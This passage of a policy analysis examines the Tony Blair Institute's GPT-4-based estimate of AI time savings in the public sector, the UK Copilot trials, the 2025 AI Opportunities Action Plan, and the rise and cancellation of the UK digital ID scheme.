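Within days of the launch, the technology site 404 Media reported that GPT-4 had produced the ratings, and interviewed researchers who thought this was ridiculous. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, compared the method to consulting a Magic 8 Ball. She said that no amount of remixing a language model's text "will turn it into a sound empirical basis" (quoted in PC Gamer's *The Tony Blair Institute 'did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results'*, 2024).

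Her criticism applies most strongly to the idea that prompting the model in several stages makes it reliable. Extra stages may remove some one-off mistakes, but if GPT-4 tends to overestimate what AI can do, it will probably do so at every stage and across thousands of tasks.

TBI replied that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results". It pointed to the rubric, the 200 test tasks and its later checks on the output, and said that Blair had told his audience such predictions could not be precise. In the full paper, TBI also defended this kind of research as a form of "the wisdom of the crowd", because GPT-4 was trained on text that reflects a vast amount of human knowledge. But crowds do well when people's errors cancel out, and a model trained repeatedly on the same optimistic forecasts may simply repeat them.

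The best evidence in TBI's favour is a comparison with an experiment on people using AI at work. GPT-4 estimated time savings of 24.7 per cent for management analysts and 19.5 per cent for project management specialists, two occupations whose tasks resembled those in the experiment. TBI called this very close to the measured result. The match is encouraging, but it covers only two of more than 900 occupations, both desk jobs. It also compares gains on selected tasks with gains across a whole job. TBI had used published experiments to refine its instructions to GPT-4, so agreement with such studies is not a fully independent test.

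The computer scientist Dallas Card makes a more careful criticism in *Credible Estimates and Open Science*. He credits TBI with openly describing its use of GPT-4, but says it published too little for anyone to repeat the work. He notes that OpenAI's earlier study of the same question combined GPT-4's ratings with human ones. TBI dismissed that approach partly because language models are "mysterious", but then relied on GPT-4 without the human ratings.

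Card also doubts that experts would have done much better. One O*NET task, for example, is to compile and analyse data on things like drainage for environmental reports. People almost certainly use some kind of AI for this already, and better tools would change what the task involves, so it isn't clear what "done by AI" would mean. This seems to be the deeper problem, because a panel of experts would also have been guessing about tasks taken out of context, even if they made TBI's estimate look more respectable.

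Researchers have continued to use language models to rate tasks. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) uses them to identify tasks on which a language model would save at least 25 per cent of the time compared with existing tools. It improves on TBI's method by using British workers' own reports of what they do and by excluding gains that ordinary software already provides. It doesn't convert its measure of exposure into an estimate of savings in pounds.

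GPT-4's ratings may have been unreliable in 2024, but they may also be too low for the AI of 2026, at least for desk work, because models have improved so much since then. TBI based its main estimate on the technology available at the time. It also modelled steady progress, in which AI saves a further 1 per cent of workers' time each year, and set aside human-level AI as probably decades away, which now looks too cautious.

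Better models have much less effect on whether saved time becomes a saving. They could help if they can do whole jobs, since a manager can cut a post more easily than make use of a few minutes saved by each member of a team. But somebody still has to decide to cut the post, or find more useful work for the person in it.

### What happened when civil servants used AI

Ministers were receptive from the start. Writing for Politico in August, Clarke (2024) described "a tight knot of Blairite ministers" who were taking up Blair's vision. The government then ran a three-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software, with 20,000 staff. Participants included staff at the Foreign Office, the Welsh Government and the Office for National Statistics, Computer Weekly reported.

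In June 2025, the UK government announced that users had saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Microsoft said in the notes to its own version of the announcement that the figure was self-reported, and its *AI Data Drop* called the trial a "user perception study". Project delivery staff reported the largest savings, at more than 35 minutes a day. Government Transformation's *Government trial shows AI use saves civil servants two weeks per year* reported that 72 per cent of participants agreed that Copilot saved them time on mundane tasks, and 71 per cent that it gave them more time for strategic ones.

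Even if everyone judged their time correctly, 26 minutes is about 6 per cent of a working day. TBI had estimated 20 per cent, or about an hour and a half. The comparison is a little unfair to TBI, because Copilot is one general tool and the estimate covered custom software, sensors and robots in full use. But it also favours TBI in one way, because most civil servants work at desks, where TBI expected AI to save the most time, while the 20 per cent was an average that included care workers and ambulance crews.

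The trial also shows why saving staff time does not easily save money. It takes about 17 people saving 26 minutes a day each to free up the equivalent of one full-time job. If they are in different teams and do different work, no manager can easily cut that job, and the time will probably go into other tasks, longer breaks or a slightly earlier finish. Some of this is good for staff and may be good for the public, but it does not reduce the wage bill.

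The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at this problem in its own trial, which provided 1,000 Copilot licences between October and December 2024. Staff reported their own time savings, and evaluators also watched some of them do set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without it, but they analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. TBI's £41 billion estimate depends on time savings making staff more productive. The department's evaluation, published in 2025, found no robust evidence that this had happened, but it had not mainly set out to measure productivity, so this does not rule out a gain.

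TBI then compared one council's tasks with the ratings in its database and found that AI could automate or improve at least 26 per cent of them, which would save a million hours and £30 million a year, according to UKAuthority's *Tony Blair Institute bangs drum for AI in local government*. TBI put the potential savings across England and Wales at up to £8 billion. The council's savings work out at £30 for every hour saved, which assumes that none of the time would be wasted. By then the government had a similar target of £45 billion in savings from digital technology, including £36 billion from simplifying and automating public services.

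Official researchers have been more careful than ministers. In January 2026 the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* said that the evidence did not yet clearly answer many of the questions that matter most for policy. The AI Security Institute has piloted a study that also starts from O*NET, but has people carry out the tasks under controlled conditions. This is a much better way to measure how much time AI saves on a task than asking a language model or relying on workers' impressions. To learn what the government gains, researchers would also have to follow whole teams for long enough to see whether they clear more cases or need fewer staff.

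## 2025 and 2026: the AI Opportunities Action Plan, digital ID and the redesign of public services

On 11 January 2025, two days before Starmer launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, Wain made his own case for AI in an article on the Labour news site LabourList, headlined *If progressives don't harness AI, the populist right will*. Nigel Farage's populist party, Reform UK, was holding a conference in Chester that day and was second to Labour in 89 seats. Wain argued that Farage would present himself as the man to disrupt a failing system, and that Labour risked becoming the system's "accidental defenders".

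Wain wanted an "enabling state" with AI at its centre, neither big nor small on principle. Every citizen would have a digital identity through which they controlled their own data. A pupil's "digital learner ID" would record attendance, attainment and learning style, and AI tutors would use it to adapt their teaching. A health ID would save patients from repeating their details at every reception desk. He expected the greatest benefit to come from combining data across services, which would let ministers see, for example, how health and education affect each other.

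He cited the alliance of technologists and populists in the United States as evidence that the right would take up AI. That is a reasonable warning about who might end up directing the technology, but it does not show that AI in public services would win voters back from Reform. In TBI's own polling later that year, about twice as many Britons saw AI as a risk to the economy as saw it as an opportunity.

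### The Action Plan and TBI's part in it

Matt Clifford, who had helped design the 2023 AI task force, wrote the Action Plan. The government agreed to take forward all fifty of his recommendations, many of which resemble earlier TBI proposals.

| | TBI's earlier proposals | Action Plan, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Ten times the planned number of AI chips, and an exascale machine within a year | Twenty times the existing public AI capacity by 2030, and "growth zones" with faster planning for data centres |
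| Data | Linked health records, and a duty on departments to open their data to one another | A National Data Library to make public data available for research and AI |
| Adoption | An AI unit in Downing Street, and AI helpers for civil servants and citizens | A "scan, pilot, scale" approach: find useful tools, test them, then spread them across government |

Blair and Hague's multiple for compute was based on a resource that was still only a proposal, while Clifford's was based on the machines Britain had by 2025. The New World put the money committed to larger supercomputers in Cambridge, Bristol and Edinburgh at £2 billion.

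Resemblance is weak evidence of influence here, because by 2025 many people in British technology policy wanted more compute and better public data. Labour had promised a National Data Library in its 2024 manifesto. Horton (2025) reported in *Tony Blair Institute backs National Data Library* that TBI's main paper on the library appeared after the Action Plan, so on that point TBI was supporting an existing government policy.

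The strongest evidence that TBI influenced the plan is that Tom Westgarth worked on the small team behind it while TBI still paid him. This gave TBI a direct part in the work, although nobody has shown which recommendations he drafted or changed. Peter Kyle's instruction to officials in May 2025 to work with TBI on the data library is also documented, but it concerns how the government carried out the plan, not how Clifford wrote it.

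Starmer differed from TBI on jobs. At the launch he said that "the question isn't the loss of jobs, it's the change in jobs", whereas TBI's savings estimate had depended on the public sector employing about a million fewer people. Two unions that help fund Labour were still concerned. LabourList's *Unions warn artificial intelligence risks 'surveillance and discrimination'* (2025) quoted Sharon Graham, the leader of Unite, who wanted workers to have a say in how employers use AI in recruitment, appraisal and discipline. Unison warned against using AI to cut "costs and human input", which is close to what TBI's estimate required.

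Dan McQuillan criticised the plan by reversing Wain's argument about populism. In *Labour's AI Action Plan*, written a day after the launch, McQuillan (2025) argued that pursuing growth through AI in place of real change would itself help the far right. He proposed "decomputing" instead. Both men think populists gain when governments fail to improve people's lives, though neither had much evidence about voters. They disagree about whether AI will improve people's lives.

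Shearer and Davies (2026), in *Code Dependency*, accept that progressives need an AI strategy but object to Labour's. They describe the party's rhetoric as "bullish and deferential" and warn that its approach could strengthen the largest technology companies' monopolies. They want wider access to AI, independent research and forms of ownership that serve the public. Their objection also applies to Wain's article, because he explained what AI would do for citizens without discussing who would own the systems.

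### A new operating model

A year later, TBI published a much fuller version of the idea, *Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI* (16 January 2026), which lists only Wain and Oliver Large as contributors. David Blunkett and John Reid, both home secretaries under Blair, wrote the foreword. The paper includes the learner ID, the health ID and the shift to prevention that Wain had argued for in his LabourList article. These ideas did not necessarily originate with him, as TBI had published a plan for technology in schools in 2023.

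In *Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI*, Large and Wain (2026) blame the failures of public services on an outdated "operating model", meaning the way the state funds, organises and delivers them. Post-war governments achieved universal access by hiring large workforces to provide standard services, and usually stepped in after something had gone wrong. This dependence on labour produces the rising costs in TBI's 2024 "doom loop", a problem economists call Baumol's cost disease. Large and Wain conclude that more money, better managers or a few AI tools will not be enough without a new model.

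Public services have deteriorated. The number of outstanding criminal cases in the Crown Court, for instance, rose from about 39,000 in 2018 to 76,957. The evidence on productivity is less consistent. Large and Wain cite figures from the accountancy firm EY showing that between 2019 and 2024 the resources going into public services rose by almost 25 per cent and output by 14 per cent, which implies a fall in productivity of about 9 per cent. They also cite an Office for National Statistics figure that puts public-sector productivity 3 per cent below its pre-pandemic level, and they don't explain the difference. A 3 per cent shortfall is a problem, but it is a weaker reason to replace the whole system than a 9 per cent fall would be.

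They also treat underinvestment as a symptom of the old model, because daily emergencies use up the money. This is partly true, but it makes their diagnosis hard to test. If a service improved after a large investment in buildings and equipment, that would suggest the money had mattered more than the model.

Their new model has three foundations:

- **Digital ID** would connect people to their records and entitlements across government. Citizens could see which service had used their data and why, and withdraw consent.
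- **Modular platforms** would work rather like a phone's operating system. Government would run the core and set the rules, and schools, hospitals and citizens would choose approved tools from competing suppliers.
- **A real-time intelligence layer** would turn events on those platforms, such as referrals, delays and absences, into warnings and suggested actions. Managers and ministers would see patterns without names attached.

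Four principles would guide the use of these systems. Government should use AI to multiply what staff can do, organise services around the citizen, act before problems grow, and encourage frontline workers to innovate. Ministers would govern by "signal and steer", setting thresholds for safety, fairness and results, watching live data, and sending help when a service crossed one. Inspectors such as Ofsted would check the data and offer early support, and funding would move towards tools with proven results.

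This would be quicker than waiting for an inspection. But when budgets and interventions depend on a measure, managers have a reason to improve the figures whether or not the service gets better. New Labour's targets had this problem, and live targets would give managers more frequent opportunities to do so.

### One pupil's path through the system

Education is the paper's most detailed example. A girl might start secondary school after missing a lot of lessons in her last year of primary. Her learner ID, which her parents would control until she was older, would carry her record to the new school. She would log in to a national education platform and use either the government's basic AI tutor or one her school had chosen. When the tutor detects that she is struggling with fractions, it would give her more practice.

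Suppose several children in her year have similar gaps. The platform offers them targeted exercises, books short tutoring sessions and alerts the school's special needs coordinator, who doesn't see their full records. The girl's parents follow her progress on a dashboard. Her head teacher sees trends across the school, the council across the area, and ministers across the country. The system records what help each child received and whether it worked, then recommends the successful methods to similar schools.

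The tutor could be wrong, though. The pupil may understand fractions but be unable to follow the long written questions. Large and Wain propose some safeguards against such mistakes. Staff could see where each warning came from and how confident the system was, the system would be checked for unfairness between groups, and trained professionals would make the decisions. A good teacher would probably spot the mistake, but the platform would already have booked the sessions, and a busy teacher might accept them.

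Her parents could update information and give feedback. The paper includes no procedure for them to appeal against a warning, no deadline for the school to correct it and no redress if it does harm. An unnecessary maths session is a small harm, but the same model would also flag benefit claimants who seem to be losing interest in looking for work, and would give judges "tailored sentencing recommendations". A right of appeal is essential in those cases, and its absence is the most serious gap in the paper.

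Large and Wain are more specific about privacy. Identifiable data would stay on the platform that collected it, staff would see personal details only when they needed them for a case, and the system would hide figures for groups small enough to identify someone. These are sensible safeguards, but the promise that people can withdraw consent conflicts with the aim of prevention. A claimant who expects a warning has a strong reason to withdraw, and a school can't make its attendance register optional. Large and Wain don't specify which uses would depend on consent.

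The costs are largely unknown. TBI puts the net benefit of digital ID at about £2 billion a year, with set-up costs recovered within three years. Large and Wain admit that nobody can fully model the platforms' costs and savings in advance. They also calculate that cutting six major diseases by a fifth would add £20 billion to GDP within five years, but this does not show that AI would achieve that reduction. In a press release for the paper, the Tony Blair Institute (2026) returned to its older estimate of up to £40 billion a year, although in July 2024 it had published a much lower figure for the first five years.

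The best working example in the paper comes from Oldham, where the council used daily attendance data to find children likely to miss school after moving up to secondary. Staff made more than 350 home visits, arranging transport and helping with uniforms, and attendance in the group rose by four percentage points. Attendance was also improving nationally, and without a comparison group it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the visits. Still, this is a practical use of data to prevent a problem, and it needed no universal digital ID. Because it relied on staff visiting homes, it supports the case for better data more than the claim that services can grow without more staff.

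### Digital ID, from proposal to cancellation

Blair's government had passed a law for national identity cards in 2006, and the coalition that took office in 2010 scrapped them. In February 2023 he and Hague proposed a digital version, with official documents such as a passport or driving licence available on a phone. Wain had supported a related idea in July 2021, when he told LabourList's readers that Covid passports would "save lives and win votes".

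TBI justified digital ID in several ways over the next few years. Wain's January 2025 article focused on convenience and better services, while other TBI work stressed savings. Another argument concerned immigration. In The New European's *How to beat the populists*, Wain urged Labour to "lean into" immigration and make more noise about deporting illegal migrants. The magazine reported that TBI considered worries about privacy and an overreaching state less important than knowing who had the right to work and claim benefits.

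When Starmer announced a digital ID in September 2025, he led with immigration. By the end of the parliament, people would need the ID, which would be free and held on a phone, to prove their right to work. It had not been in Labour's manifesto. A petition against it gathered nearly three million signatures. The petition's supporters feared mass surveillance and thought nobody should have to register with a state-controlled identity system. Other objections were that a breach could expose millions of people's details, that people without smartphones would lose out, and that ministers would keep finding new uses for the ID.

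TBI could answer some of this criticism. A well-designed ID can reveal less than a paper document, for instance by confirming that someone is over 18 without giving a date of birth. But it was reasonable to expect new uses, because TBI itself proposed connecting the same credential to health, education, welfare and justice. A person might accept an ID for starting a job but still object to it linking all their public records.

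The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, said ministers had made their position harder by announcing a compulsory scheme before they had settled the details or built public support. The immigration argument was also a poor way to introduce a scheme meant to improve services. Employers already had to check workers' documents, and those who deliberately hire people illegally could ignore a digital check as easily as a paper one.

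In January 2026 the government dropped the requirement to use the new ID. Right-to-work checks would still become digital, but workers could rely on other documents, such as a passport. TBI published Large and Wain's paper within days. Large and Wain still called for a "universal" ID for every citizen, but based it on consent. They said the stronger argument for it was now public frustration with slow and fragmented services.

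Wain defended voluntary use. This position fits better with his LabourList article, where he presented digital identity as a way to give people control of their data, than with TBI's argument about immigration. People may well choose an ID that saves them time, as they chose online banking. But a voluntary ID is much less useful for identifying people who are working illegally, because they can decline to have one.

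Burnham cancelled the scheme in July 2026, the month he became prime minister. Two months later Blair was still pressing governments to use AI, including in intelligence work and policy decisions. He warned that politicians who failed to adapt would face "profound and compounding disadvantage" (Harding, 2026, *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair*).

### Public services without a universal ID

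Britain still has digital identity services that predate Starmer's scheme and do not depend on it. People use GOV.UK One Login to sign in to government services, and the government has been developing a digital wallet for official documents, starting with a card for military veterans. Many migrants prove their status with an eVisa. Private companies can also check identities, including for employers. Large and Wain had wanted to build the national ID by expanding One Login, which remains in use despite the scheme's cancellation.

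Much of their model could work with these services and the records each part of the state already holds. Schools can track attendance and the NHS can develop its app without a national credential. The National Parking Platform, which Large and Wain cite as a modular platform, lets drivers pay through whichever app they prefer. Even the intelligence layer could begin inside a single service, as it has with school attendance.

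Large and Wain want a job loss or a new baby to update several departments' records and trigger checks for help automatically. This is difficult without a shared ID. Officials can match people by details such as name, date of birth and address, but people move house, change their names and appear under different spellings, so some would miss out on help and others might have their records mixed up.

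A voluntary ID would reduce these errors only for people who chose to have one. People without a smartphone, a settled address or much trust in government would probably be the least likely to sign up, and they include many of the people preventive services most need to reach. Estonia and Singapore, the paper's two models for digital ID, both require citizens to hold an identity card. Britain would be trying to get similar results without that requirement.

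TBI's September 2026 paper, *Leading in the Age of AI*, focuses on the machinery of government. According to the summary on TBI's *Shaping policy & debate* page, TBI wants a more powerful centre of government to push departments to change how they use technology. In January, Large and Wain wanted the centre to act as a steward and leave more decisions to the front line, although they also wanted to revive the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit. The September proposal is closer to the AI Mission Control that TBI and Faculty proposed for Downing Street in 2024.

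A stronger centre could partly make up for the cancellation by requiring departments to adopt common standards and share data, which they have often been slow to do voluntarily. But Large and Wain had relied on digital ID to show citizens who was using their records and to let them refuse. If departments link the same records out of public view, the government will need another way to give people that control.
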